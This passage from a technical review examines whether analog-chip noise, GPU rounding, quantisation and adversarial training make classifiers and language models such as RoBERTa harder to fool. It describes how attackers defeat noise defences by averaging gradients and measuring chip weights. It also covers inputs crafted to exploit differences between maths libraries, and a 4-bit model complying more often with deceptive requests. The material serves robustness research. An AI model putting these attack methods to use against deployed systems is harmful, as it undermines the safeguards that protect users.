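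Noise mainly undoes attacks that only just succeed. Wu, Pan and colleagues (2021), in *Attacking Adversarial Attacks as A Defense*, took images that already fooled an ordinary CIFAR-10 network and added random noise of up to 8/255 per colour value:

| Attack | Accuracy before the noise | Accuracy after the noise |
|---|---|---|
| DeepFool | 0.83% | 74.57% |
| Square | 0.39% | 56.41% |
| PGD | 0% | 0% |

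DeepFool searches for a very small change that fools the network, so, like Square, it leaves the image close to the point where the network's answer changes. An attacker who expects noise can push the image further, as PGD does, so the chip may resist Square partly because the attack stops so close to that point.

### What the standard checks miss

Athalye and colleagues listed five signs of masked gradients:

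- One-step attacks work better than attacks with many steps.
- Black-box attacks work better than white-box ones.
- Attacks with no limit on the change still don't always succeed.
- Random sampling finds adversarial examples that gradient attacks miss.
- Raising the limit on the change doesn't raise the success rate.

They warned that the list might be incomplete, but other researchers began to treat the absence of all five signs as evidence that a defence was sound. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, found a counterexample called parametric noise injection, which shows none of the signs. This defence adds Gaussian noise to a network's weights or layer outputs and learns during adversarial training how much to add.

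The table gives accuracy on ImageNet photographs under PGD. The network without noise also had adversarial training.

| Network and attack strength | Noise in | No noise | Noise, ordinary PGD | Noise, averaged gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, 2/255 | weights | 65.44% | 70.26% | 62.70% |
| ResNet-50, 2/255 | outputs | 65.44% | 66.74% | 59.04% |
| ResNet-50, 4/255 | weights | 50.94% | 60.60% | 44.50% |
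| ResNet-50, 4/255 | outputs | 50.94% | 55.12% | 42.64% |
| DeiT-S, 2/255 | weights | 42.33% | 44.84% | 40.60% |

(DeiT-S is an image transformer. Popovic and colleagues averaged 25 draws for the ResNet and five for the transformer.)

In every row, noise appeared to help until the attacker averaged over it, and then the network did worse than it would have without noise. These tests are close to the analog case because the noise is Gaussian and is added to the weights or outputs, and one of the networks is a transformer.

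Noise during adversarial training probably weakened the training attacks too, so the network may have learned less from them. Its clean accuracy rose slightly, which fits that explanation. A chip that adds its noise after training would avoid this problem, so it might protect the network better.

Square and OnePixel avoid the problem of masked gradients, but they still rely on noisy scores. Suppose a change lowers the correct label's score by 0.1 and each reading has noise of 0.5. Comparing one reading from before the change with one from after it shows the drop only 56% of the time. A gradient-free attack therefore needs repeated readings as much as PGD needs repeated gradients, but Lammie and colleagues don't report taking any repeated readings.

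Averaging at a single point can itself fall short. Eustratiadis, Gouk and colleagues (2022), in *Attacking Adversarial Defences by Smoothing the Loss Landscape*, found that many noise defences leave a jagged loss surface, where the exact gradient at one point is a poor guide to the surface nearby. They therefore averaged over slightly shifted copies of the input as well:

$$\frac{1}{mn}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\sum_{j=1}^{n} \nabla_x L\left(h_j(x+\eta_i), y\right), \qquad \eta_i \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I),$$

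where $h_j$ is the network under the $j$-th noise draw. They used 16 copies and 16 draws, or 256 gradients per step.

On CIFAR-10, parametric noise injection kept 50.6% accuracy under ordinary PGD, 49.1% when the attacker averaged over noise alone, and 34.8% when the attacker averaged over both. Someone who ran only the usual attack, which averages over noise alone, would have concluded that the defence was sound. For the three other noise defences tested, averaging over noise alone lowered accuracy by 4.5 to 13.6 points, and averaging over both lowered it by 11.7 to 25.3 points.

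Averaging may not remove the protection that Lammie and colleagues found with frozen noise, drawn only once, since there may have been no randomness to average away. Jaggedness is also an unlikely explanation for it, because a fixed error in a weight or output leaves the function as smooth as before. (The converters' rounding does create small steps, but the digital accelerator rounds too.)

*Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* recommends testing a deterministic version of any random defence, and a chip model with frozen noise is one such version. A long PGD run against one known noise draw would take little compute and would show how much of the robustness does not depend on randomness.

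### Attacks that run on the hardware

In a hardware-in-the-loop attack, the attacker runs the target hardware while building the adversarial input. Roy and colleagues simulated one against their RRAM arrays. They ran each image through the analog network, recorded the values at every layer, and computed the gradient as if the multiplications had been exact.

They also simulated an attacker who can see only the analog network's scores. This attacker trains three substitute networks to imitate the scores and runs PGD on the substitutes. The table gives accuracy on the least exact array.

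| Attack | Digital network | Analog, attacker unaware | Analog, attacker aware |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, PGD, 1/255 | 19.64% | 54.98% | 28.84% |
| CIFAR-10, PGD, 2/255 | 0.51% | 17.22% | 1.87% |
| CIFAR-100, PGD, 1/255 | 5.78% | 28.47% | 9.73% |
| ImageNet, PGD, 1/255 | 0.40% | 10.30% | 0.80% |
| CIFAR-10, substitutes, 4/255 | 18.91% | 30.35% | 1.27% |

In the four PGD rows, the aware attacker removed 74% to 96% of the protection. Some of the remaining protection may be due to the approximate gradient. On CIFAR-10, this array improves overall accuracy against the aware attacker only if attacks make up more than about 31% of inputs, compared with 10% for the unaware attacker. With the aware attacker, the threshold is about 80% for CIFAR-100 and 95% for ImageNet.

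In the substitute attack, the analog network did far worse than the digital one. Roy and colleagues don't explain why the gap is so large, and the experiment would be worth repeating. Still, the result shows that this attacker could overcome the array's errors without access to the weights or layer values.

Unlike a physical chip, these simulated arrays had no random noise, so the experiment measures only what the attacker gains by learning about the hardware's fixed errors.

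Lammie and colleagues took the attack to their phase-change chip with the following procedure for PGD:

1. Send 2,000 random input vectors through each array and estimate the weights that best explain the outputs.
2. Run the current images through the chip, recording the inputs to each layer and the final scores.
3. Put the estimated weights and recorded values into a software copy of the network and compute the gradient there.
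4. Change the images and go back to step 2.

The attacker has to estimate the weights because programming noise makes them differ from the intended ones. With $x_b$ for the test vectors and $\tilde{y}_b$ for the measured outputs, the estimate is

$$\hat{G} = \arg\min_{G} \sum_{b} \left\lVert G x_b - \tilde{y}_b \right\rVert_2.$$

This step already averages over noise, because the attacker has 2,000 measurements to solve for only 256 weights in each column of an array. In an ordinary regression with those numbers and inputs of standard deviation 1, the error in each weight would be about 1/42 of the noise in a single output. The attacker therefore learns the fixed programming errors quite precisely.

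In steps 2 and 3, by contrast, the layer inputs and scores come from a noisy pass, and the November 2024 preprint by Lammie and colleagues doesn't report averaging gradients over repeated passes. Repeating each evaluation ten times made the measured success rate more stable, but it didn't help the attacker choose a direction.

They attacked 1,000 test images, 100 from each class, with PGD and OnePixel. These attacks succeeded more often than those built on the software model of the chip, but less often than attacks on the digital accelerator.

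The protection therefore survived an attacker with full access who measured the chip carefully but did not average gradients. Nobody has reported what happens when the attacker does average them. Averaging over 25 passes per step would make the attack take 25 times as long, which is awkward on the chip because the steps must run in sequence while the conductances drift. The simulated chip avoids this problem, so averaging could be tested there first.

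### What GBDA already averages

GBDA already does some averaging, for reasons unrelated to hardware. It takes many steps, and its optimiser, Adam, keeps a running average of recent gradients. At Adam's usual setting, this reduces independent noise about as much as a plain average of 19 draws. In the earlier example, it would raise the chance of the right sign from 58% to about 81% if the true gradient changes slowly from step to step.

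GBDA also averages over ten random mixtures of token embeddings at each step. On a physical chip, each mixture would be subject to different noise, so this averaging would also help the attack. It may not help in the simulation, because Lammie and colleagues' model draws its output noise once per batch. If the ten mixtures were processed as one batch, they all received the same noise.

The types of noise therefore affect a GBDA attacker on the same chip quite differently.

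| Source | Does GBDA average it out? | Is it an obstacle? |
|---|---|---|
| Read and output noise | partly, over steps and perhaps over mixtures | yes, mostly in short attacks |
| Programming noise | no | no, it is part of the function under attack |
| Drift | no | hardly, at about 0.03% in 20 seconds an hour after writing |
| Converter rounding | no | only if the attacker has no smooth substitute for it |

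The optimiser has nothing to average in a single step, although the gradient hardly guides such a short attack anyway. Over 64 or 128 steps, the optimiser should already have averaged out much of the noise that is redrawn, so extra passes per step would probably strengthen GBDA less than they strengthen PGD.

The final stage does not benefit in this way, because GBDA still picks its sentence based on one noisy pass. The margin $\kappa$ pushes the mixtures well past the point where the label changes, but a sampled sentence may be much closer to that point. If the measured protection on RoBERTa is an artefact, this selection is a more likely cause than noisy gradients.

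### Does an attack work only on one chip?

Lammie and colleagues argue that few attackers could carry out the hardware attack. It requires either measurements from inside the chip, which may be unavailable, or a realistic model of the hardware, which may take too long to build. They add that every chip has its own errors, so an attacker could not reuse inputs made for one chip against many devices.

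Some of the evidence supports them. Attacks built on their chip were stronger than attacks built on a general model of it, so the measurements helped the attacker. Roy and colleagues also found that using the wrong hardware model can be worse for the attacker than using none. When an attacker used the least exact array to attack the most exact one, the network kept 43.45% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 17.56% when the attacker assumed digital hardware. (Their text gives the second figure as 0.60%, which is the ImageNet result in their table.) But when the target was closer to the attacker's array, the imperfect model helped the attacker, cutting accuracy from 46.12% to 31.78%.

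The chip experiment provides evidence that attacks are not specific to one device. In the main tests, the attacker built every image on the general model, without using the chip, and the success rates on the chip and the model were close. If small differences between devices spoiled attacks, those images should have failed much more often on the real chip. Roy and colleagues' substitute attack also transferred well between arrays, leaving accuracy at 1.27% on the matching array and at 1.45% and 1.95% on the other two.

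Adversarial text may transfer even more easily. When Guo and colleagues altered hypotheses using GPT-2 as the target, the altered versions flipped about 95% of RoBERTa's correct answers. GPT-2 and RoBERTa differ from each other far more than two chips programmed with the same weights do.

An attacker who wants to fool many chips could also apply expectation over transformation to the chips, simulating many sets of programming errors and averaging the gradients over those rather than over passes. The resulting attack should work on most devices with similar errors, though it should be somewhat weaker against any one of them than an attack tailored to that device.

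The difficulty of an attack deters some attackers, but Athalye and colleagues argue that making an attack slower does not make a model more robust. They also argue that a credible threat model should at least let the attacker know the architecture and training method and submit queries. Protection that depends on nobody measuring the chip relies on secrecy, and it weakens once an attacker can buy the same hardware. Lammie and colleagues acknowledge that adaptive white-box attackers have defeated defences that lack proofs of robustness.

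### When noise gives a guarantee

Under the right conditions, noise can protect a model from every attacker, including one who knows all about it. In randomised smoothing, the operator adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every number in the input, runs the model many times and returns the most common label. Let $p_A$ be the probability of that label and $p_B$ the probability of the runner-up. Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter proved in 2019 that no change to the input shorter than

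$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right)$$

can alter the returned label. Here $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve, and the length of a change is the square root of the sum of its squared coordinates.

With $\sigma = 0.5$, $p_A = 0.9$ and $p_B = 0.1$,

$$R = 0.25 \times (1.28 + 1.28) = 0.64.$$

Changing the input moves the whole cloud of noisy inputs by the same amount. If the move is short compared with $\sigma$, the old and new clouds mostly overlap, so the votes can't change much. In the worst case, a flat boundary separates the two labels. A 90% majority then puts the boundary 1.28 standard deviations away, which is 0.64 when $\sigma = 0.5$.

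On a CIFAR-10 image with colours scaled from 0 to 1, a length of 0.64 allows every value to change by about 2.9/255 at once. In practice, the operator must estimate the probabilities from a limited number of passes. If 900 of 1,000 passes give the same label, a cautious lower estimate of $p_A$ is about 0.87, and the radius shrinks to about 0.56.

Smoothing needs careful testing wherever the proof does not apply. *Sequential Randomized Smoothing for Adversarially Robust Speech Recognition* (2021) warns that noisy gradients make ordinary attacks on a smoothed model look weaker than they should, and attacks its own defence with averaged gradients.

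Chip noise fails most of the conditions for the guarantee:

| What the proof needs | What the chip does |
|---|---|
| noise added to the input | adds noise during and after each analog multiplication |
| Gaussian noise with the same known spread in every direction | adds noise that varies between devices and layers, and partly with the signal |
| a fresh, independent draw on each pass | repeats its programming errors, and some read noise persists |
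| the most common label over many passes | gives one label from one pass |

Noise inside a network could still support a guarantee if there were a known bound on how far an input change can move the signal before the noise is added. For the first layer of an image network, the weight matrix determines that bound. Suppose the matrix can at most double the length of a change, and the output noise has a standard deviation of 0.05. With the same vote shares as before, the radius would be 0.064 at the layer's output and 0.032 at the input. This assumes that the operator takes a majority vote and that the other errors in that layer do not vary with the input.

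The calculation is harder for RoBERTa because a digital shortcut carries each token's vector around the attention arrays and adds it back afterwards. Part of an attacker's change therefore bypasses the noise in the first arrays, and self-attention mixes the altered vectors before noise is added to the whole signal. A guarantee would need a bound on how much that mixing can magnify a change. Lammie and colleagues measured attack success and did not claim a guarantee.

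### What a radius means for words

An operator could instead meet the conditions of the proof by adding the noise digitally to RoBERTa's embeddings. The guarantee would then directly cover free-vector attacks whose total change across all tokens is shorter than $R$.

The protection would cover a change of words only if the new embeddings lay within the radius. If "got" and "received" are 1.0 apart, a radius of 0.64 is too small to cover swapping them. Covering the swap with the same vote shares would require $\sigma = 0.78$. At that noise level, the noisy vector for "got" would be closer to "received" than to "got" in about 26% of draws, and it could also be closer to one of the some 50,000 other tokens in the vocabulary. The model would have to identify the relation between the sentences with this much noise added to every word.

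For NLI, a larger radius can also be harmful. The proof depends only on distance, so a radius that covers the swap from "got" to "received" also covers every other swap of the same length or less. If "third" and "fourth" are that close, the guarantee means the model gives the same answer for both. In the example of the third transmission from American 11, that swap changes the correct answer, so the model must get at least one of the two pairs wrong.

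A guarantee for text works better if it covers a list of allowed replacements instead of a distance. In 2019, Robin Jia and colleagues trained models with this kind of guarantee, without using noise, by calculating limits on how far any combination of listed substitutions could move the model's scores. They reported about 75% accuracy on SNLI against substitutions chosen by an attacker. The guarantee depends on the quality of the list. If the list treats "kid" and "girl" as interchangeable, the guarantee can cover an answer that ought to change when one word replaces the other.

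## Does rounding in ordinary digital hardware also affect robustness?

Ordinary processors don't have analog noise, but they round the result of almost every addition and multiplication. This can change a model's answer to an unaltered input, though only if the model was almost undecided. Developers also round a model's weights on purpose to save memory, and the evidence is mixed on whether this makes the model harder to fool.

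### Why the order of addition matters

Floating-point numbers keep a fixed number of significant digits. BF16, a 16-bit format common in language models, has no value between 1 and about 1.0078. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, add 1, 0.0016 and 0.0027 in two orders:

- Starting with 1, the first sum is 1.0016, which rounds back to 1. Adding 0.0027 gives 1.0027, which also rounds back to 1.
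- Starting with the two small numbers, the first sum is 0.0043. Adding 1 gives 1.0043, which is closer to 1.0078 than to 1.

With 32-bit numbers (FP32), both orders give the same result here. But 0.1, −0.1 and 0.2 give two different totals even in FP32.

A GPU divides a long sum among many blocks of threads. In one common method, each block adds its subtotal to a shared total as soon as it finishes, so the order of addition can change from run to run. In *Impacts of floating-point non-associativity on reproducibility for HPC and deep learning applications*, Shanmugavelu, Taillefumier and colleagues (2024) shuffled lists of a million 64-bit numbers and found that the totals changed by less than $10^{-12}$. Programmers can prevent these run-to-run differences by fixing the order in which the GPU adds the subtotals.

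Transformers mostly multiply matrices, and the order of additions in a matrix multiplication is usually stable. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) reports that a single device typically repeats its results exactly, but two types of GPU may run different routines for the same multiplication. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) adds that the order can also change with batch size, the number of inputs processed together.

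*Hardware-Triggered Backdoors* (Möller, Imgrund and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a matrix calculation whose exact answer is 1. Nvidia's A100 GPU returned 0.99999994, and the newer H100 returned 0.99999905.

### When an unaltered input changes class

In *Robustness of deep learning classification to adversarial input on GPUs*, Shanmugavelu, Taillefumier and colleagues (2025) asked whether such differences affect robustness. They began with a linear classifier that adds 1,000 products and chooses a class by whether the total reaches a threshold. For inputs exactly on the decision boundary, adding the products in different orders gave different classes.

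The effect occurred only very close to the boundary. When the researchers imposed the orders themselves, some inputs changed class at distances up to about $2.4 \times 10^{-9}$. In 1,000 ordinary runs on an H100, the limit was about $0.7 \times 10^{-9}$.

Running large matrix multiplications on the same GPU could also influence the order from outside. An automated search chose the matrix sizes, and the best sizes pushed the classifier towards the desired class in at least 82.7% of runs. This worked only on inputs close enough to the boundary for some order to change the result.

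They then tested graph neural networks (GraphSAGE, GAT and GCN) on the CORA, CiteSeer and PubMed datasets. These networks classify linked items, such as papers that cite each other. They add up information from each item's neighbours, and the standard software does this in no fixed order. None of the tests included a transformer or an NLI task.

To find harmful orders, the researchers put a permutation matrix $P$ in front of each sum. If $S_i$ is the list of products that make up output $i$, then

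$$y_i = \sum_j (P S_i)_j,$$

and the search looks for the $P$ that raises the model's loss the most. It makes $P$ continuous with the Gumbel-softmax, which GBDA uses for tokens, and converts the result back to a real ordering at the end. The gradient probably gives little guidance, because backpropagation treats addition as exact, and in exact arithmetic the order makes no difference. The researchers call the method heuristic, so the worst possible order could be more harmful than the one it finds.

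The table shows how many of 500 CORA inputs GraphSAGE classified correctly, averaged over 100 trained networks. The targeted attack searches for inputs close to the decision boundary.

| Change to the input | Fixed order | 10,000 ordinary runs (observed) | Background workload (observed) | Learned order (assumed possible) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 405 | 405 | 403 | 402 |
| PGD, $\epsilon = 10^{-3}$ | 348 | 348 | 348 | 348 |
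| PGD, $\epsilon = 10^{-2}$ | 326 | 326 | 313 | 309 |
| Targeted, $\epsilon = 10^{-2}$ | 316 | 316 | 303 | 298 |
| Random noise, $\epsilon = 10^{-1}$ | 402 | 402 | 389 | 383 |

Ordinary variation between runs did not change average accuracy, even though one error in 10,000 runs was enough to count an input as misclassified. Accuracy fell only when the researchers chose a harmful background workload or assumed that the GPU could add numbers in any order. For the background workload, they counted an input only if the workload made the network misclassify it in at least 75% of 1,000 runs.

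Shanmugavelu and colleagues conclude that standard tests may overestimate robustness by up to 4.6%, a figure they give for the targeted attack at $10^{-2}$. The averages in the table don't match that figure. They show a loss of 2.6 percentage points (13 of 500 inputs) from the background workload and 3.6 points from the learned order. The losses also appear and disappear as the attack gets stronger. With PGD, there is no loss at $10^{-3}$ but a loss of 13 inputs at $10^{-2}$, and the researchers don't explain why.

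Separate tests recorded the order in which GPUs added numbers and compared runs using a correlation that is 1 for identical orders and around 0 for unrelated ones. On Nvidia's GH200, the most common correlation was 0.66 between runs without a background workload, and the average was 0.67 between runs with and without one. The workload changed the shape of the distribution more than its average. The older V100 had a narrower range of correlations. Dividing the GH200 into smaller virtual GPUs made the order more consistent, while limiting its power had little effect. The tests did not check whether changes in order altered any model's answers.

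### How noise can both expose errors and hinder attacks

Shanmugavelu and colleagues found that numerical noise exposes errors, whereas Lammie and colleagues found that analog noise makes attacks less successful. Both findings can be true because the two kinds of noise differ greatly in size.

The A100 and H100 results above differ by about one part in a million, while a typical analog multiplication is off by about 15%. Analog read noise also changes each time the chip runs, but rounding gives the same result unless the order of operations or the numbers change. Neither kind of error is always Gaussian. In 2024 tests by Shanmugavelu and colleagues, one way of adding numbers on a GPU produced clearly non-Gaussian errors.

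Suppose the noise in the correct label's lead over the highest-scoring wrong label has a standard deviation of 0.000001 from rounding and 0.5 from analog hardware.

| Input | Correct label's lead | Chance of error with rounding | Chance of error with analog noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear case | 2 | 0% | 0.003% |
| Near tie | 0.0000005 | 31% | 50% |
| Attack that barely works | −0.2 | 100% | 66% |
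| Strong attack | −3 | 100% | 100% |

Rounding affects the model's prediction only when two labels have nearly equal scores. Analog noise also restores the correct label in about a third of the attacks that barely succeed, which lowers the attack success rate. It is large enough to disturb the gradients that an attacker follows, whereas FP32 rounding hardly affects them.

How researchers count errors matters too. If they counted even one error in 10,000 passes as a failure, as in the graph experiments, the clear case would fail on the analog hardware about 27% of the time, and analog noise would look harmful too.

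Few ordinary inputs are close enough to a tie for FP32 rounding to matter. If 5% of MNLI pairs had leads spread evenly between −0.5 and 0.5, only about one pair in ten million would be within 0.000001 of a tie.

An attacker can deliberately create inputs so close to the boundary between two classes that rounding differences change the result. In *Adversarial Inputs for Linear Algebra Backends*, Möller, Pirch and colleagues (2025) built images that a network classifies differently depending on which mathematics library runs the network. Their search pulls the image towards a different class for each library, which keeps it near the boundary. They note that text leaves an attacker fewer possible inputs to choose from, so it may be hard to find a sentence pair this close to the boundary.

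BIFOLD, a Berlin research institute involved in the work, describes a defence against these attacks that adds noise generated from a secret key. The noise is too small to affect ordinary predictions, but it makes the differences between libraries hard for an attacker to detect. It would not protect against a strong PGD attack.

### How much do language models vary?

BF16 rounds much more coarsely than FP32, and its rounding errors can change what a language model writes. Yuan and colleagues ran four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters under 12 combinations of GPU type, number of GPUs and batch size. The models always chose the most probable next token, so in exact arithmetic each model would have given the same answers under all 12 combinations.

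| Model | Test | Standard deviation of accuracy, BF16 | FP32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | AIME'24 | 9.15 points | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | MATH500 | 1.04 points | 0.12 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | AIME'24 | 1.71 points | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | MATH500 | 0.83 points | 0 |

(AIME'24 has only 30 problems, so each one is worth 3.3 points.)

In one example, "know" had a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%, but in another run "have" had 46.65% and "know" 46.64%. DeepSeek's model writes long chains of reasoning, so a single changed word has more opportunities to affect the answer.

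None of these measurements concerns NLI, and RoBERTa doesn't generate a long answer in which a small rounding difference could spread from one token to the next. In BF16, a sentence pair could still change label if the probabilities of its top two labels were only a few percentage points apart.

Average accuracy can hide changes in individual predictions. *Dataset-Level Metrics Mask Non-Determinism* (2026) measures a flip rate for each input, the share of settings whose answer differs from the most common one. A pair labelled entailment at seven of eight batch sizes would have a flip rate of 12.5%. Measuring flip rates on clean MNLI pairs would show how many apparent attack successes might be due to rounding.

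### Low-precision weights

Quantisation stores each weight $r$ as a small integer $q$, using a scale $S$ and an offset $Z$:

$$r = S(q - Z).$$

With 4 bits, $q$ can take 16 values. If a group of weights ranges from −0.30 to 0.45, the step between values is 0.75/15 = 0.05, and a weight of 0.12 is rounded to 0.10. The error is −0.02 every time the model runs.

An attacker who knows the original weights and the rounding method can therefore reproduce the errors exactly. Agnihotri, Xu and Vath (2026) did this in *Jagged Robustness* for a 4-bit version of Qwen3-4B, a language model with 4 billion parameters. Their copy had weights that matched the quantised model's bit for bit, and it used an ordinary number format, so they could compute gradients through it. The attacker doesn't need to average over random draws, because the weights stay the same from one run to the next.

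The most encouraging result for text classifiers comes from a study that did not test such an attacker. *The Impact of Quantization on the Robustness of Transformer-based Text Classifiers* (Neshaei, Boreshban and colleagues, 2024) reports that 8-bit weights raised the accuracy of BERT and DistilBERT under attack by an average of 18.68 points. On film reviews altered by TextFooler, BERT's accuracy rose from 5.99% to 27.00%.

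But they tested both versions of each model on the same altered texts. The original models' very low accuracy suggests that the attacks targeted them. If so, the experiment measures how well the attacks transfer to the 8-bit models. TextFooler, like Square, stops as soon as it fools its target, so a small change in the weights can often restore the right answer. Running TextFooler directly on the 8-bit models would show whether they are harder to fool.

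Later studies give mixed results:

- *GenoArmory* (2025) used TextFooler and BERT-ATTACK on quantised transformers that read DNA sequences. Quantisation made one family of models considerably harder to fool and had almost no effect on another. One quantisation method, which removes unusually large values, gave attackers a higher success rate than the traditional methods did.
- *Smaller = Weaker?* (2025) tested models that write code. Models with 1 to 3 billion parameters generally became more robust after quantisation, while some larger ones became less robust. On one set of programming problems, the original Llama models were more robust than the quantised ones in 15 of 18 comparisons.
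- *Towards Reasoning Ability of Small Language Models* (2025) reports no significant effect on altered mathematics problems.

Results on ordinary typing errors are more consistent, but they don't measure resistance to attack. In *Reliability Scaling Laws for Quantized Large Language Models*, Ayadi, Daróczi and colleagues (2026) added typos, slang, emoji and other changes to trivia questions. They conclude that quantisation makes models more robust. For the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, however, 4-bit accuracy only stayed close to the original's, though with some quantisation methods the model's uncertainty better separated right answers from wrong ones.

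Quantisation can also affect some abilities more than others. In Agnihotri and colleagues' tests, 4-bit Qwen3-4B lost 4.4 points on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and gained 0.4 on a test of truthfulness. It complied with deceptive requests 53.7% of the time, up from 42.7% before quantisation. Each test used only 300 items, so differences of a few points could be due to chance, but the 11-point rise is less likely to be.

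There is little evidence on NLI. *Decomposed Trust* (2025) tests compressed language models on MNLI pairs altered by TextFooler and other attacks, but it compresses them by approximating weight matrices with smaller ones, not by rounding. Searches found only one experiment that directly attacked a low-precision NLI model. In that experiment, Lammie and colleagues found that RoBERTa was harder to fool on a simulated 4-bit accelerator than in exact software.

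## Does adversarial training carry over from image classifiers to language models?

Adversarial training fits a model to examples perturbed to raise its loss. It makes image classifiers harder to fool but lowers their accuracy on clean images. The results differ for language models and depend heavily on whether the training perturbs embeddings or words.

### Training on the worst case

Ordinary training minimises the average loss on the training inputs. Mądry and colleagues replaced each input with the worst one that an attacker could reach from it:

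$$\min_{\theta} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \left[ \max_{\lVert \delta \rVert \le \epsilon} L\left(f_\theta(x+\delta), y\right) \right].$$

PGD finds an approximate solution to the inner problem, and an ordinary training step then adjusts the weights $\theta$ to lower the loss on the altered input. PGD must search again for every batch because the weights have changed.

A made-up classifier shows why adversarial training can reduce accuracy on clean inputs. Suppose it adds up one strong feature worth 1.0 and 100 weak ones worth 0.02 each, so the correct label leads by 3. An attacker who can lower every feature by 0.05 reduces that lead by 5.05, and the classifier picks the wrong label. A classifier that uses only the strong feature leads by 1 on clean inputs and by 0.95 under attack. Adversarial training therefore favours dropping the weak features, although they help classify ordinary images.

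One of the image networks that Tao and colleagues trained this way lost about 15 points of clean accuracy but became much more resistant to strong attacks. *FreeLB* (Zhu, Cheng and colleagues, 2019) cites losses of clean accuracy as high as 10% on CIFAR-10 and 15% on ImageNet. It also reports that training takes about an order of magnitude longer, since each PGD step needs its own pass through the network. Taking fewer steps saves time, but *FreeLB* cites work by Chongli Qin and colleagues showing that this can leave the network with a jagged loss surface and vulnerable to stronger attacks.

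Adversarial training is still a standard defence for image classifiers. *AdaGAT* (2025) calls it a foundational method for obtaining a robust classifier. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) adds a component to adversarially trained networks and raises one network's accuracy under a combination of attacks by 4.99 points. Accuracy on clean images falls modestly, which the paper describes as a common trade-off.

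### FreeLB

Zhu and colleagues brought the method to transformers mainly to improve accuracy on ordinary text. Their algorithm adds free vectors to the token embeddings and limits the total length of the change across all tokens to $\epsilon$. For each batch it works as follows:

1. Start from a small random perturbation $\delta$.
2. Run the model on the perturbed embeddings. A single backward pass gives the gradient of the loss for both the weights and $\delta$.
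3. Add $1/K$ of the weight gradient to a running total.
4. Move $\delta$ a distance $\alpha$ along its own gradient, and shorten it if it is now longer than $\epsilon$.
5. After $K$ rounds of steps 2 to 4, update the weights once, using the running total.

FreeLB updates the weights using the average of the weight gradients from throughout the adversarial search, whereas standard PGD training uses only the gradient at the final perturbation. If the gradient for some weight is 0.2 at the random start, 0.5 after one step and 0.8 after two, FreeLB updates that weight using the average, 0.5. The model therefore trains on perturbations of several strengths with about as much computation as one PGD search. An earlier shortcut, FreeAT, updates the weights after every step, so each perturbation is computed for weights that have since changed.

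Dropout complicates the search because it switches off random units on each pass of RoBERTa's fine-tuning, so successive steps attack slightly different networks, much as they would on a chip whose noise changes with each pass. Zhu and colleagues keep the same units switched off for all $K$ steps. On RTE, a small entailment corpus, this raised median accuracy from 87.14% to 88.13%, compared with 85.61% for ordinary fine-tuning.

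The table gives development-set scores for the larger RoBERTa. CoLA, a test of grammaticality, is scored by a correlation instead of accuracy. SMART is a related method from the same year.

| Task | Training examples | Ordinary | PGD | FreeAT | FreeLB | SMART |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 393,000 | 90.2 | 90.5 | 90.0 | 90.6 | 91.1 |
| RTE | 2,500 | 86.6 | 87.4 | 86.7 | 88.1 | 92.0 |
| CoLA | 8,500 | 68.0 | 69.7 | 68.8 | 71.1 | 70.6 |

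Clean accuracy rose, contrary to what one would expect from the image results. On MNLI, FreeLB raised accuracy by only 0.4 points, or about 40 pairs in the development set, and FreeAT scored slightly below ordinary training. The smaller BERT gained more on MNLI's test sets, rising from 84.6% to 85.7% on matched pairs and from 83.4% to 84.6% on mismatched pairs. But its accuracy on one paraphrase task fell from 84.8% to 83.5%.

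The larger gains on small datasets suggest that the perturbations help by preventing overfitting. Jiang, He and colleagues (2019) designed *SMART* to do this. It penalises any difference between the model's predictions for the clean and perturbed embeddings, whether or not the prediction is correct. A second component stops each update from changing the predictions too much.

In an ablation on a BERT model, the perturbation penalty alone raised MNLI accuracy from 84.5% to 85.4%, and combining it with a limit on updates raised accuracy to 85.6%. On RTE, the penalty alone raised accuracy from 63.5% to 71.2%, and the limit alone raised it to 70.8%. The limit involves no adversarial search, so much of the benefit on a small corpus is available without that search.

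Jiang and colleagues also present results on ANLI as evidence of robustness to attack. When they trained the larger RoBERTa on ANLI and three other corpora, SMART raised test accuracy from 53.7% to 57.1%. Most of the gain came from the third round of ANLI, where accuracy rose from 44.4% to 50.3%, but it fell in the first round from 73.8% to 72.4%. ANLI is a fixed test set, and nobody wrote its pairs to fool the SMART model, so the result shows better accuracy on hard pairs but doesn't measure how the model would respond to an attacker.

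### Do perturbed embeddings protect against changed words?

Training against small changes to a sentence's embeddings does not guarantee robustness to word substitutions. A small ball around the original embeddings contains no other real sentence, so a sentence with a substituted word lies outside the region used in training. Zhu and colleagues describe their embedding-space attacker as strictly stronger than one who edits text, because it can make changes that no text could produce, but that would require the allowed region to contain the edited sentences as well.

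They did find that FreeLB made models more stable inside the ball. In 2,000-step PGD searches on RTE, the median worst-case rise in loss was 0.00051 for an ordinary model and 0.00030 for a FreeLB model. They chose the radius for each input so that the FreeLB model would not make a mistake, which partly explains the small numbers. A second comparison, with radii chosen to suit the PGD-trained model, also favoured FreeLB, but neither comparison changed any words in the input.

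Altinisik, Sajjad and colleagues (2022), in *Impact of Adversarial Training on Robustness and Generalizability of Language Models*, tested word changes directly. They trained BERT to classify short (MR) and long (IMDB) film reviews as positive or negative. They trained some models on embeddings perturbed by three PGD steps, some on texts altered by word-substitution attacks, and others with ordinary data augmentation, such as translating a review into another language and back.

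They then ran four word-substitution attacks, including TextFooler, on each model. The attack figures below are averages over the four attacks, and the times are for four passes over IMDB.

| Training | Attack success, MR / IMDB | Clean accuracy, MR / IMDB | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 62.0% / 63.8% | 85.27% / 93.49% | 79 |
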